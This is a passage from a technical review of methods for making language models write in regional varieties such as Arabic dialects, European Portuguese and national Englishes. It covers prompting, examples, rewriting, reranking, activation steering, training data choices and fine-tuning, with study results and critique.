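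The researchers tested the instruction only as a whole, so the result doesn't show whether "not MSA" adds anything to the dialect's name. The instruction may also have lowered the quality of Fanar's replies. A Gemini judge rated the model's Syrian replies 4.25 out of 5 for coherence without the instruction and 3.74 with it.

Writing the prompt in the variety is less reliable on its own. Fanar's score of 0.02 came from prompts already in Egyptian. Robinson and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.31 between how dialectal a prompt and its reply were. Prompts with little dialect rarely produced strongly dialectal replies, but strongly dialectal prompts produced everything from pure MSA to dialect.

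Other common advice has little direct evidence. Listing dialect markers in the prompt should help with vocabulary and spelling, because Oh and colleagues found that strong models apply word and spelling rules consistently. However, those models were converting finished American text, not writing new answers. Robinson and colleagues mention promising early signs that a carefully written preamble helps, but give no figures.

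Repeating the instruction in later turns is an obvious response to the drift seen in weaker models. P3B3 can't show whether it works, because Ferreira and colleagues gave the instruction only once. The 14-turn conversation in *AL-QASIDA* is at least a warning that repetition can fail. It consisted of seven user messages and seven replies from GPT-4o:

- The third message asked for Egyptian, and the reply began in dialect but switched to MSA after three words.
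- After two more messages about the dialect, the replies scored 30% and 0% for dialectness. The second of these offered, in MSA, to begin speaking Egyptian.
- The seventh message quoted three MSA words that GPT-4o had been using and asked again for Egyptian. The reply scored 75%.

One conversation can't establish that quoting the wrong words made the difference, but the tactic is easy to test.

A model's earlier replies are part of its prompt, so a reply in the wrong variety may encourage another. *AlexandriaX 2026* (El Mekki, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in translating into Arabic dialects. One team found that its model did worse with its own earlier translations as context than with human translations or no context, but another team got its best results with model-written context. Deleting or correcting a reply in the wrong variety before continuing is still reasonable,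 though neither result is a direct test of this.

### Adding examples

Few-shot prompting places sample requests and answers before the real request. Robinson and colleagues gave Command-R+ five examples per dialect, translated from an earlier study. ADI2 rose in every genre, whether the user wrote in dialect or asked for it in English. They published the gains as a chart, without exact scores.

They also report that the number of examples had a correlation with ADI2 of 0.32 for English requests and 0.12 for prompts in dialect. These figures are a poor measure of the gain from examples, because only Command-R+ received them, so the correlations also reflect differences between models. Other features of the prompt predicted little. For prompts in dialect, the instruction template accounted for 1.7% of the variation in scores and the genre for 1.2%, while prompt length had a correlation of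 −0.09.

Examples also helped a much newer model, Gemma-4-31B, translate short banking queries between Arabic varieties in the AlexandriaX competition. With only an instruction, it scored 24.69 on spBLEU, a form of BLEU that compares pieces of words. With up to 32 retrieved examples in the target dialect, it scored 27.94, and a further generation step raised this to 28.40, the best result in the task. Copying the query unchanged scored 12.81. On a different task, a team that had already fine-tuned a smaller model got only modest gains from retrieved examples.

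Older results for African American English are less encouraging. In *Vernacular?*, Aich, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, for opinions on subjects such as policing and affirmative action. They scored the replies by how typical the words were of African American tweets. Averaged over all models and subjects, the score rose from a baseline of 0.03 to 0.26 with an instruction alone. Adding examples brought no overall benefit, with scores of 0.21 for one example and 0.22 for two.

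The examples were transcripts of African American speakers on YouTube. Even when the transcripts contained no stereotypes, the models produced stereotyped language, including spellings such as *fo sho* and *dey*. A score based on tweets may reward such spellings. The opinions in the replies also shifted towards those in the examples. A developer who wants a model to copy only the dialect should therefore use examples on varied subjects and check that the examples' content doesn't appear in the answers.

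### Rewriting a draft one rule at a time

Another approach is to have the model write its answer in the standard variety, then convert the draft into the target dialect. Oh and colleagues developed a version of this to produce training and test data. Their models kept returning to standard American grammar when given all the grammar rules at once, so they had the models apply one rule per pass.

In one example, an American user is trying to organise "my linen closet". The Irish version has "me hot press", which changes both the pronoun and the noun. A single pass might handle the noun, but the pronoun is a grammatical change, which gets its own pass.

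The result depends on how precise each rule is. One eWAVE rule covers second-person plural pronouns other than *you*, including *y'all*, *youse* and *you guys*, but only one or two of these may be right for a given dialect. Bad examples also cause errors. An automatically generated guide from earlier work illustrated a tense rule by changing "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum," and models that followed it began deleting time expressions from other sentences. Oh and colleagues rewrote the guides with native linguists, who had also selected the rules.

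Native speakers preferred the resulting text to that of an earlier system, Trans-EnV, in 98.8% of comparisons. This is good evidence for the whole procedure but not for applying rules separately, because Trans-EnV did that too. The improvement more likely comes from better rules and the added vocabulary and spelling changes. The evidence for applying rules separately is what the researchers observed while building the data.

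Twenty rules would mean twenty extra passes, and each could introduce a mistake. If each pass independently damaged 2% of texts, about a third would be damaged by the end (1 − 0.98²⁰). The method is therefore better suited to preparing documents or training data, where someone can check the result, than to live conversation.

### Selecting or biasing the output

A program can also generate several answers with a model and keep the one that best fits the variety, or push the model towards certain words during generation. *A Comparison of Methods to Bias Translation Toward Portuguese Variants* (Costa and Padó, 2026) compared both methods with fine-tuning and with prompting a large language model. Fine-tuning and the first two methods started from OPUS-MT, a small English–Portuguese translation model that already accepts a tag for European or Brazilian Portuguese. Even with the tag, OPUS-MT's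 European translations were further from the human references than its Brazilian ones.

The test had 2,597 sentences from English Wikipedia, divided into three groups: articles chosen for words that differ between the two countries, articles about people, places and things linked to one of them, and random articles. The table gives chrF, which measures the overlap in short character sequences with a human translation, for European Portuguese:

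| Method | Differing words | Regional subjects | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT with European tag | 61.06 | 69.43 | 66.37 |
| Biased generation | 61.57 | 69.52 | 66.14 |
| Fine-tuned on about 2,800 pairs | 66.96 | 72.89 | 69.33 |
| Fine-tuned on about 50,000 pairs | 66.36 | 72.07 | 68.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 68.83 | 74.49 | 72.44 |

**Reranking** is missing from the table because it did not translate every sentence. OPUS-MT produced 50 candidates for each sentence, and the PeroVaz classifier chose the most European one. For about 35% of sentences, the classifier labelled none of the candidates as European, and Costa and Padó left these sentences untranslated. On sentences translated into both varieties, reranking raised chrF for differing words from 60.66 to 61.76 but lowered it by 2.2 points for regional subjects and 1.5 for random articles.

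PeroVaz tends to label a sentence Brazilian when it contains no marker, so many of the rejected candidates may have been acceptable in Portugal. A practical system would keep the model's first choice when there is no marker. Many of the 50 candidates were also too similar for the choice to matter.

**Biased generation** used two lists of about 60 words and phrases, one European and one Brazilian. Before each new token, the program calculated and applied a small change to the model's hidden states to make the European words more probable and the Brazilian ones less so. The model's weights stayed the same. The largest gain was half a point.

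Word lists can be counterproductive because they don't distinguish between a word's meanings. The European list includes *fato*, which means "suit" in Portugal. But *fato* is also the Brazilian spelling of "fact", which is *facto* in Portugal, so favouring the word everywhere could introduce the leakage the list is meant to prevent.

Fine-tuning on only 2,800 sentence pairs raised scores by 3 to 6 points. Adding data from another source did not help, probably because most of it was short sentences unlike those in the test.

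Gemini did best, with a short prompt that named the variety and gave no examples. Costa and Padó report an average gain of about 2.5 points in their text, but their scores show gains of 5 to 8. Part of the gain comes from better translation in general, since Gemini also beat OPUS-MT by 2.5 to 3.9 points in Brazilian Portuguese. Subtracting the Brazilian gain from the European one leaves an average of 3.3 points for Gemini and 2.7 for the model fine-tuned on 2,800 pairs, a much smaller difference than before the subtraction. The test sentences may also have been in Gemini's training data, because they have been public since 2023.

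Selecting among candidates works better when the model can produce good ones. Alali and Issam (2026), in *Maastricht University at AMIYA*, sampled 20 answers from Jais-2-8B, which they had already fine-tuned on Moroccan Arabic, and kept the one with the highest ADI2. The average ADI2 rose from 0.38 to 0.51, but some increase was almost guaranteed because the researchers used ADI2 both to choose the answers and to evaluate them. Translation quality, measured by chrF++ (a relative of chrF), fell from 0.44 to 0.40, and generation took several times as long.

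Selection can also aim for general quality. Minimum Bayes risk decoding compares the candidates with one another and keeps the one most like the rest. In AlexandriaX, this raised one fine-tuned system's spBLEU from 31.42 to 32.47 with 48 candidates. But selection can only find dialect that the model has already produced, and if the model writes mostly MSA, the candidate most like the rest will probably be MSA too.

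### Steering the model's activations

Activation steering changes the numbers inside a model while it writes. Elozeiri and colleagues started with sentence pairs that had the same meaning in MSA and in a dialect. They fed each sentence to the model as if it were the model's own reply and recorded the hidden states at one layer, averaged over the sentence's tokens. If *h*(*s*) is that average for a sentence *s*, the steering direction is

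*v* = average of [*h*(dialect sentence) − *h*(MSA sentence)] over all pairs

Since both sentences in a pair mean the same thing, subtracting one from the other removes most of the meaning and leaves mainly the difference in variety. While the model writes a reply, a program changes the hidden state at that layer to

*h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength. The researchers did this for the first 30 tokens of each reply, with α between 1 and 3.

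They compared this with a narrower method that changes only individual neurons, the units inside each layer. They picked neurons that were often active on one dialect but not on most other varieties, and multiplied their activations by 2 in ALLaM and 4 in Fanar. These are the ADI2 scores for prompts written in dialect:

| Model and dialect | Prompt alone | Instruction added | Neurons | Whole direction |
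|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM, Egyptian | 0.306 | 0.631 | 0.468 | 0.512 |
| ALLaM, Moroccan | 0.168 | 0.518 | 0.308 | 0.310 |
| ALLaM, Saudi | 0.036 | 0.194 | 0.027 | 0.124 |
| ALLaM, Syrian | 0.094 | 0.260 | 0.062 | 0.156 |
| Fanar, Egyptian | 0.018 | 0.383 | 0.119 | 0.384 |
| Fanar, Moroccan | 0.025 | 0.345 | 0.070 | 0.410 |
| Fanar, Saudi | 0.004 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Fanar, Syrian | 0.006 | 0.158 | 0.007 | 0.044 |

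Steering with the whole direction beat steering with the neurons in every row, but the plain instruction beat the whole direction in six of the eight. Steering had a clear advantage only for Fanar's Moroccan Arabic. The study did not test combining the instruction with steering, which would be the obvious next step for a developer whose instruction works only partly.

With prompts in MSA, changing the selected neurons reduced ADI2 to zero. Steering with the whole direction still produced some dialect, with ALLaM reaching 0.29 for Moroccan and 0.22 for Egyptian, but Fanar never exceeded 0.10. The selected neurons accounted for only 5% to 21% of the steering direction, which helps explain why changing them was less effective.

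Native speakers, two per dialect, rated the outputs from 1 to 5. Steering raised the authenticity of ALLaM's Egyptian from 2.9 to 4.3 with almost no loss of fluency. It reduced the quality of Fanar's outputs much more. Fanar's Moroccan became more authentic (1.5 to 3.3), but its fluency fell from 3.9 to 2.2 and its coherence from 3.7 to 2.5. Coherence also fell in Fanar's Egyptian, from 4.6 to 3.9, and Syrian, from 4.6 to 4.1.

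The Gemini judge did not detect the damage to Fanar's Moroccan Arabic and rated the steered replies higher overall than the originals. This also weakens the judge's finding that, in Fanar, steering produced better replies than the instruction did, because the human raters did not assess the replies produced with the instruction.

Steering adds no measurable time per token, though steered replies in the timing test were 17% longer. The steering direction became stable with about 4,000 sentence pairs, and many dialects have no parallel collection of that size. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not offer. The best layer and strength differed between models and dialects, so each new combination must be tested for both dialect and quality.

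### When training becomes worthwhile

Training is worth considering when a clear instruction, good examples and a newer model all leave the output on held-out prompts well short of native text. For Fanar's Saudi Arabic, the remedies tried without training failed, with ADI2 staying below 0.03 for the instruction, the neurons and the whole direction. ALLaM reached 0.19 with the instruction alone, so a developer who can change models should do so before training Fanar.

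A glossary can correct a few dozen words, but it becomes unwieldy when a model lacks much of a dialect's vocabulary or makes grammatical mistakes throughout. Selecting among 20 or 50 sampled answers won't help if none of them contains the right form.

Some remedies work but cost too much to use on every answer. Five examples of 300 tokens each add 1,500 tokens to a prompt, or 1.5 billion over a million requests. Reusing stored computation for the repeated text reduces that cost, but sampling 20 answers still requires generating 20 times as much text. Fine-tuning has a large initial cost, so it makes more sense for a busy service than for occasional use.

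A developer who publishes a model's weights has a different reason to train. The developer can add a system prompt to its own application, but can't ensure that everyone who downloads the weights will do the same. If users should get European Portuguese without asking, as galisep wanted from EuroLLM, the developer has to change the model's default.

Before training, the developer should save the original model's results with the best prompt, then compare the fine-tuned model's results with them. Elozeiri's steering, for example, looks impressive compared with a model given no instruction, but much less so compared with one given a good instruction.

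## Choosing and preparing training data for a variety

A model learns the errors in its training text along with the variety. Developers can get that text in four main ways, each with its own typical errors:

| Source | Main advantage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic text | Real vocabulary and grammar | Text in the wrong variety slips in, and little of it is conversation |
| Rule-based conversion of standard text | Unlimited supply, with a record of every change | Broken or overloaded sentences |
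| Text written by a language model | Ready-made questions and answers | The model's own default variety and stereotypes |
| Translation by native speakers | Dialect on any chosen subject | Traces of the source language |

### Authentic text

For AMALIA, Simplício and colleagues began with 195 terabytes of files from Arquivo.pt, Portugal's web archive. They removed every site with a Brazilian ".br" address, extracted the text, and dropped short lines and duplicates. They then filtered the text by language and removed repetitive passages and personal data. A classifier graded the remaining text, and the team kept what was graded high or medium. This left 5.8 billion tokens, about 5% of the text in the training phase that used it.

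A web address is only a rough guide to variety. A Brazilian blog at a ".com" address passes the filter, and so does a Brazilian writer's article on a site from Portugal. The language check doesn't catch either, because both are in Portuguese.

Web pages also contain few pairs of questions and answers. Sousa and colleagues faced a similar shortage of English sentences paired with European Portuguese translations. They used Google Translate to turn authentic European Portuguese into English, then trained their model to translate the English back into the original Portuguese. Any translation errors were therefore in the model's input, while the Portuguese it learned to produce was authentic. The same approach could produce training data for an assistant by having a language model write questions that authentic paragraphs answer.

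Painter and colleagues took their English text from the International Corpus of English (ICE), which has about a million words of speech and writing for each national variety. They could not get every part because some national teams never replied. Cleaning removed almost half of the text they did get. None of the 18 parts they used was specifically Northern British, although that was one of the three varieties they wanted their models to write.

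### Rule-based conversion

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) provides conversion rules for 189 of the 235 grammatical features in eWAVE. Each rule finds a pattern in a parsed sentence and rewrites it. One rule produces a passive found in Colloquial Singapore English by inserting *give* and moving the main verb to the end. It would turn "The thief was caught by the police" into "The thief give the police catch".

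Native speakers checked about 19,000 pairs of sentences. Of the 92 rules with enough examples to judge, 74 were correct more than 95% of the time, and none fell below 81%. Whole questions were acceptable less often after conversion, at 82.7% for Chicano English and 66.1% for Indian English. Ziems and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the larger number of features in Indian English. Eight changes that are each 95% reliable would all be correct about 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

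Multi-VALUE was designed mainly to test and improve how well models understand dialect. Awkward sentences can still be useful for that, but they do more harm as examples of good answers. Oh and colleagues show an Australian conversion that turned "Look for places with full parking lots" into "Look places full parking lots". The result is ungrammatical, and it keeps the American term *parking lots* because the rules don't change vocabulary. They chose the example to make their own method look better, but the unchanged vocabulary is a limitation of the whole approach.

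Painter and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to convert the preferred answers in their training data. Some conversions failed, which left about 11,800 pairs for Australian English, 15,400 for Northern British and 18,400 for Indian. *EnDive* (2025) also reports that the success rate varied with the dataset and the dialect. Developers should check which conversions failed, because the training set will lack the kinds of sentences the program can't convert.

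### Text written by a language model

A language model can produce text in a variety by converting existing text or writing new answers. *EnDive* gave GPT-4o three example sentences from eWAVE for each dialect and asked it to rewrite standard English in that dialect. Simplício and colleagues had Gemma 3-27B write answers in European Portuguese because they judged it the best open model for that variety. They also translated English data with their own model. A Portuguese linguist curated 200 examples, but these made up fewer than 19,000 of the roughly 3.2 billion tokens in the fine-tuning data. Any Brazilian forms produced by Gemma or the translation model could therefore have greatly outnumbered the linguist's examples.

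Model-written text can need a lot of correction. For *BaatCheet* (2026), a collection of dialogues in Indian languages, native speakers reviewed 344 dialogues, most of them written by GPT-4o-mini. They changed 37% of the turns and at least one turn in 72% of the dialogues. GPT-4o-mini is an old model and these are separate languages, so the rates may not carry over to regional varieties. But the problems reported, such as overly formal phrasing and awkward mixing of languages, would also matter in dialect data.

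Generated text can also misrepresent the place it depicts. For *Alexandria*, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote English conversations set in 13 Arab countries. In one set in Saudi Arabia, people performed Umrah, a pilgrimage to Mecca, in Medina. Another, set in Jordan, relied on a Syrian expression. The translators skipped about 3% of the sentences as irrelevant.

### Translation by native speakers

For *Alexandria*, 55 participants translated 107,000 conversational turns into their local dialects over six months. Their instructions were to use colloquial phrasing, avoid Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) and spell words as they normally would. A second speaker from the same country then reviewed each conversation. If the translator came from another region, the reviewer could correct typing and punctuation but not the dialect. Reviewers left 68.4% of the turns unchanged, made minor edits to 30.6% and found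 major problems in 1%.

Without such instructions, translators can slip into the standard variety. *Alexandria* cites an analysis that found the "Moroccan Arabic" in FLORES+, a widely used translation test, to be essentially MSA. Even a good translation may follow the English too closely. The *Alexandria* translators were mostly graduate students, whose dialect may differ from that of older or less educated speakers.

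### The DialectLLM pipeline

Oh and colleagues combined generated text with rules that native speakers had checked. Their DialectLLM pipeline turns American conversations into eight other national varieties of English:

1. The researchers collected possible differences from American English. They took the grammar from eWAVE. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 searched the web for differences in vocabulary and spelling, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked that these were genuine.
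2. Native speakers rated each difference from 1 (never used) to 4 (required). Irish, Scottish, Indian, Nigerian and Philippine English had three raters each. The other varieties had one specialist linguist each.
3. Language models wrote American conversations around words that differ between varieties. In some, the user avoids the word so that the assistant has to supply it. "What should I use to protect myself from the rain?" should produce *umbrella*, for example.
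4. A program sampled the rules for each conversation. It always selected those rated 4, selected those rated 3 with a probability of 60% and those rated 2 with a probability of 30%, and never selected those rated 1. British *ring* for *call* got a 3 because both are natural in Britain, so both remain in the data.
5. Language models made the changes, with a separate pass for each grammar rule.
6. In the revision stage, the pipeline checked vocabulary and spelling again. It undid some changes with low ratings and added some that the models had missed. If no person had rated a word, a language model did, and only a 4 was enough to keep the change.

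One of their examples, shortened here, becomes Australian in three stages:

| Stage | Sentence |
|---|---|
| American original | The theater poster was different from the sign, so we plan to get takeout. |
| Vocabulary | The theater poster was different from the sign, so we plan to get takeaway. |
| Spelling | The theatre poster was different from the sign, so we plan to get takeaway. |
| Grammar | The theatre poster was different to the sign, so we plan to get takeaway. |

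The full example also changes "Are you coming?", addressed to several people, to "Are youse coming?" An Australian might say this to friends, but the annotators did not want an assistant to write *youse*.

The conversations keep their American content, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. An Irish user in this data may have Irish vocabulary and American assumptions.

### What speakers say and what they want an assistant to write

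The DialectLLM annotators rejected up to 90% of eWAVE's features, depending on the dialect, as unsuitable for an assistant's replies. Earlier projects had applied the same features to both sides of a conversation, which trains an assistant to imitate its users' most informal speech. Oh and colleagues therefore made one version of the data with features that users might write and another with only the features that suit an assistant.

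The distinction between users and assistants explains only part of the disagreement with eWAVE. Annotators' ratings of how people speak matched eWAVE's for only 34% of features on average, and their ratings for assistants matched for 16%. Some eWAVE features are dated or limited to one region of a country, so they would be a poor choice for either users or assistants.

In a follow-up test, native speakers of six dialects each compared 100 pairs of replies. They preferred the more restrained version 81% of the time and the version with all the users' features 4% of the time. Irish speakers chose the restrained version in 99% of pairs, while Indian speakers chose it in 53% and had no clear preference in 41%.

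The instructions given to raters probably influenced these results. Oh and colleagues told grammar raters that models should respond "in a grammatically correct manner". In a related comparison, they told annotators that a model generally should not use nonstandard constructions. The Australian ratings also came from a single linguist. The 90% figure is a good reason to ask speakers about each feature, but developers should not use it as a quota for other languages. Removing every nonstandard feature from Egyptian Arabic would leave MSA, which is the problem the developer is trying to fix.

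The 98.8% preference for DialectLLM over Trans-EnV came from native speakers who had not helped build the data, three for each of six dialects (Australian, Indian, Irish, Nigerian, Philippine and Scottish English). They compared 120 conversations, and the median of the three ratings decided each comparison.

Trans-EnV is only one earlier method, and the instructions were to choose the less bad version if both were bad, so a large win over it does not show that the text sounds native. In one Australian sample, even the assistant's version says "That there sounds like an exciting adventure" and recommends places with "chockers car parks" (full ones). Comparing the data with replies written by native speakers would be a harder test.

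### Register, domain and balance

Text in the right variety can still be in the wrong style. Painter and colleagues describe ICE as mostly formal or semi-formal, with legal proceedings, academic writing and scripted broadcasts, and warn that their models may not generalise to informal language. A developer who wants a conversational assistant could train only on the more informal parts of ICE. Oh and colleagues used mostly conversation transcripts from ICE for a test because these often had more dialect features than its formal writing.

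Cleaning can narrow the range of styles further. Sousa and colleagues started with about 4 million Portuguese documents, half of them from social media. A filter for low-quality text, based on features such as length and the share of common function words, cut the social media documents from about 2 million to 260,000. Journalism made up 73% of the final 1.7 million documents and 86% of the Portuguese tokens. News articles seldom address the reader directly, so they give a model few examples of *tu*, commands or everyday advice.

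The training data also needs a reasonable balance between varieties. After cleaning, ICE had 1.9 million tokens for Hong Kong but only 383,000 for Malaysia, so a model trained on all of it would be trained on about five times as much Hong Kong English as Malaysian English. The developer can limit the larger collection, which wastes data, or repeat the smaller one, which makes the model more likely to memorise particular texts.

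### Training related varieties together or apart

Rodríguez, Gamallo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models for Underrepresented Varieties*, compared joint and separate training for European Portuguese and Galician. Galician comes from north-western Spain, and some scholars count it as a variety of Portuguese. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures, shown here in millions of tokens:

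| Training text | Combined model | Portuguese model | Galician model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Portuguese | 250 | 250 | 29 |
| Galician | 232 | 29 | 232 |
| Spanish and English | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Instructions with answers | 72.2 | 72.2 | 28.5 |

The combined model beat the Portuguese model on four of six Portuguese tasks, and beat the Galician model on eight of twelve Galician tasks and tied on one. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that combining the varieties works better. However, the combined model was also trained on more text, and on more than twice as many instructions as the Galician model. Even the separate models were trained on some data from the other variety.

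The tasks mostly tested abilities such as reading comprehension, reasoning and translation, so their results can't show whether joint training causes leakage. Human evaluators compared the combined model's writing only with the original Llama's, not with that of the separate models. The combined model made fewer errors of form than Llama, especially in Galician, where Llama often mixed in Spanish and English.

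Joint training is sensible for two small, closely related varieties, as long as the developer tests each one for leakage. Adding Brazilian text to a European Portuguese dataset is riskier, because most models already lean towards Brazilian. Labelling every text with its variety lets the developer try both joint and separate training later.

The study also found that a clean collection of 540 million tokens gave better results than a noisy one of 2.95 billion on all six Portuguese tasks and eleven of the twelve Galician ones. Part of the noisy collection's size came from repeated texts. Cleaning may not explain all of the improvement, because the clean mixture also had two and a half times as many instructions.

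### Checks before training

A variety classifier can remove text in the wrong variety, but a strict one may keep mostly stereotyped text. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 genuine European Portuguese sentences contain a marker, a word typical of the variety such as *autocarro* ("bus"). If the classifier keeps 90% of these and 10% of the rest, 340 sentences remain, and 79% of them have a marker, up from 30%. A model trained on them could learn to put such words into almost everything it writes.

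It is safer to discard only the text that a classifier confidently assigns to another variety. Sousa and colleagues did something similar with hand-labelled news texts. They kept texts marked "both" as well as those marked "European", since either kind is valid in Portugal.

General quality filters can also remove good dialect text. Rodríguez and colleagues filtered web text by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. A model trained mostly on the standard variety may assign a low probability to dialect text even when it is well written. Before using such a filter, a developer can run it on a few hundred texts by native speakers of the dialect and see how many it removes.

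Native speakers should then review a random sample of the remaining examples. The DialectLLM annotations suggest asking them separately whether people in their country would say this and whether an assistant should write it. If they find no errors in a sample of 200, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%, or 1,500 bad examples in a set of 100,000.

Finally, the test set should come from a different source and a different generator than the training data. Oh et al. used separate seed words for their training and test conversations, but produced both with the same pipeline. A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B identified the variety in 75% to 99% of those test conversations, depending on their type and length, but in only 58% of the ICE texts. Part of the drop is because some ICE texts would be acceptable in several varieties. The model may also have learned patterns that appear in the pipeline's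 output but not in real speech.

Having people write the test answers only partly solves the problem. *BaatCheet* keeps its human-translated test dialogues out of training, but takes them from the same sources as its training dialogues. Splitting the data by website, author or project before converting or translating it prevents this overlap. For generated data, the test prompts and reference answers should come from people or from a different model. The judge can also be related to the model that generated the training data. AMALIA, for example, learned from answers by Google's Gemma, and Google's Gemini then scored its European Portuguese, so it is useful to have native speakers check for errors that Gemma and Gemini may share.

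## How to fine-tune a model for a variety

Before collecting examples, a developer has to choose between a model that always writes the target variety and one that switches when the prompt names a variety. galisep wanted the first kind from EuroLLM. A company that serves both Lisbon and São Paulo with one model needs the second. Both kinds can use the same training method, but they need different examples.

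### Training examples for the two kinds of model

For a model that always writes European Portuguese, the examples are ordinary prompts that name no variety, each paired with a European answer. For a model that switches, the same prompt appears several times with different requests. These could be the examples for a question about getting around without a car:

| Request in the prompt | Model that always writes European | Model that switches |
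|---|---|---|
| None | *autocarro* | The developer's chosen default |
| European Portuguese | *autocarro* | *autocarro* |
| Brazilian Portuguese | No examples | *ônibus* |

Fine-tuning lowers cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to each correct next token. Suppose half the answers contain *autocarro* and half *ônibus*, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes them. The best the model can do is give each word 50%, which makes −ln *p* equal to ln 2, or about 0.69, at every such choice. If the prompt names the variety, the model can bring that value close to zero, but only by using the name. If every answer is in European Portuguese, the name adds no information, and the model can reach the same low value while ignoring it.

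A switching model therefore needs contrasting examples, and it also needs some with no request. Otherwise its default is left to chance.

The request can be either a variety tag or a plain sentence such as "Answer in Egyptian Arabic". A variety tag is a fixed label that the developer puts in the prompt during both training and use. An application can insert the tag based on a user's settings. A sentence suits users who type their own requests, and it draws on what the model already associates with the variety's name.

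### Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM, with and without a tag

In *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM*, Barmandah (2025) tested how much it helps to begin each training instruction with a tag naming the dialect. The data consisted of 5,466 synthetic pairs of instructions and answers, half in Hijazi, from western Saudi Arabia, and half in Najdi, from the centre. Barmandah used about 4,370 of the pairs for training, with tags in one version and without them in the other.

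Both versions used LoRA on ALLaM-7B with rank 32 and a scaling factor, α, of 64. The scaling factor divided by the rank sets how strongly the added matrices affect the output, so each adapted layer uses *W* + (64/32)*BA*. Dropout of 0.1 switched off a random tenth of the inputs to the added matrices at each step to discourage memorisation, which was a sensible precaution because training went through the data 15 times.

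A classifier then sorted the outputs into Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine, Maghrebi or Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Barmandah's measure of MSA leakage is the average probability that the classifier gave to MSA, not the share of answers labelled MSA:

| Model | Classified as Gulf | MSA leakage |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B before tuning | 47.97% | 32.63% |
| Tuned without a tag | 80.50% | 9.26% |
| Tuned with a tag | 84.21% | 6.21% |

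Fine-tuning without the tag produced about 90% of the gain in Gulf output. The reasoning about cross-entropy would predict this, since every training answer was Saudi and the model could learn a Saudi default without any label. The tag added another 3.7 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of roughly 4.5 points for two independent samples of about 550 answers.

The tag is mainly meant to make the model answer in the requested dialect, Hijazi or Najdi, but the classifier can't show whether it does. The classifier has a single Gulf class, so it counts a Najdi answer to a request for Hijazi as a success. Two other results weakly suggest that the tag helped the model tell the dialects apart. With the tag, the model predicted unseen answers better, and its answers overlapped slightly more with the reference answers (24.80 against 23.70 on chrF++). A direct test would give the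 model the same prompts with each tag in turn and ask Hijazi and Najdi speakers which dialect each answer was in.

Three native speakers also rated the answers. The tagged version scored 68.83% for dialect and the untagged one 66.92%. If these percentages were converted from a five-point scale, the scores are about 3.4 and 3.3 out of five, so the dialect was recognisable but far from perfect. The raters gave Llama-3.1-8B only 28.17%, although the classifier had labelled 65.55% of its answers Gulf, so the classifier probably labelled far too many answers Gulf. The raters did not score ALLaM before tuning, so their ratings cannot confirm the gain over the original model.

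Barmandah also reports no comparison with an untuned ALLaM given a clear request in words, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain prompting alone would have produced. The tuned model always writes Saudi Arabic, and a tag selects which of two kinds. Because the fine-tuning data contained no MSA answers, the experiment gives little evidence of whether the model can still write MSA on request.

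### Teaching one model to switch

Al Kautsar and colleagues fine-tuned three models on requests for both MSA and the dialects of 13 countries. The table shows GlotLID's exact match rates:

| Model | Dialect match, before → after | MSA match, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.064 → 0.127 | 0.785 → 0.700 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.041 → 0.077 | 0.827 → 0.744 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.164 → 0.170 | 0.780 → 0.769 |

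After fine-tuning, the match rate for Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) fell in all three models by more than the rate for dialects rose. GlotLID's codes don't correspond well to Arabic countries, so the absolute rates mean little, but they can still be compared because the same tool measured them before and after fine-tuning. The quality of the replies often improved. For example, GPT-5's quality score for Qwen's MSA replies rose from 0.549 to 0.800.

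A shortage of examples is one plausible reason for the weak control. The dataset has 3,471 dialogues in dialect, or about 267 per country, including any set aside for testing. That may be enough to teach a model to sound colloquial, but not to distinguish 13 dialects.

A larger dataset gave more encouraging results in translation. In *alkhder at AlexandriaX-2026*, Alkhder, Pasa and colleagues (2026) trained one set of LoRA matrices to translate English conversations into Arabic dialects. They started from NileChat-3B, a small model specialised in Arabic dialects, and used QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the frozen weights to four bits each. Every prompt named the dialect in words and gave the country, the topic, the speakers' genders and up to four earlier turns.

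The available data ranged from 3,150 turns for Tunisia to 16,043 for Palestine, so Alkhder and colleagues used 2,500 turns from each of 11 countries. Training took about an hour on one graphics processor (GPU).

The model's output varied with the requested dialect by more than a few substituted words. Tunisians often mix French or English words in Latin script into their writing, while Syrians rarely do. Such words made up 3.97% of the model's Tunisian output, compared with 6.88% in the human translations, and 0.13% of its Syrian output, compared with 0.08%. The conversations also differed between countries, so the dialect named in the request may not explain the whole difference.

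Naming dialects in words also lets a model translate into dialects that had no training examples, though unreliably. Libyan and Sudanese, which had none, scored 14.74 and 16.13 on spBLEU, against an average of 20.56 for all 13 dialects. Alkhder and colleagues inspected 60 translations, about five per country, and found that 11 confused dialect with MSA. Six of the 11 were Libyan or Sudanese.

The conversation history caused a separate problem, because the earlier turns contained human translations during training but the model's own translations in use, which lowered its score. Developers who want to prevent drift in a chat model could include some training conversations in which an earlier reply is in the wrong variety and the next is in the correct one, though Alkhder and colleagues did not test this.

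### DiaLLM's first two stages

Painter and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each variety. To build DiaLLM, they continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, each on the 19.9 million tokens of cleaned ICE text, and updated all the weights. Anyone reusing the published settings should first check the training length, because 64,000 steps of 512 sequences each would mean going through this small corpus hundreds of times at ordinary sequence lengths.

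Painter and colleagues then used supervised fine-tuning to train one model per variety from each of the three base models, making three passes through answers that Multi-VALUE had converted into Australian, Indian or Northern British English. The prompts did not request a variety, so each model learned to use its variety by default. The researchers acknowledge that an application using these models would need to know which variety to serve, and that the cost grows with each variety.

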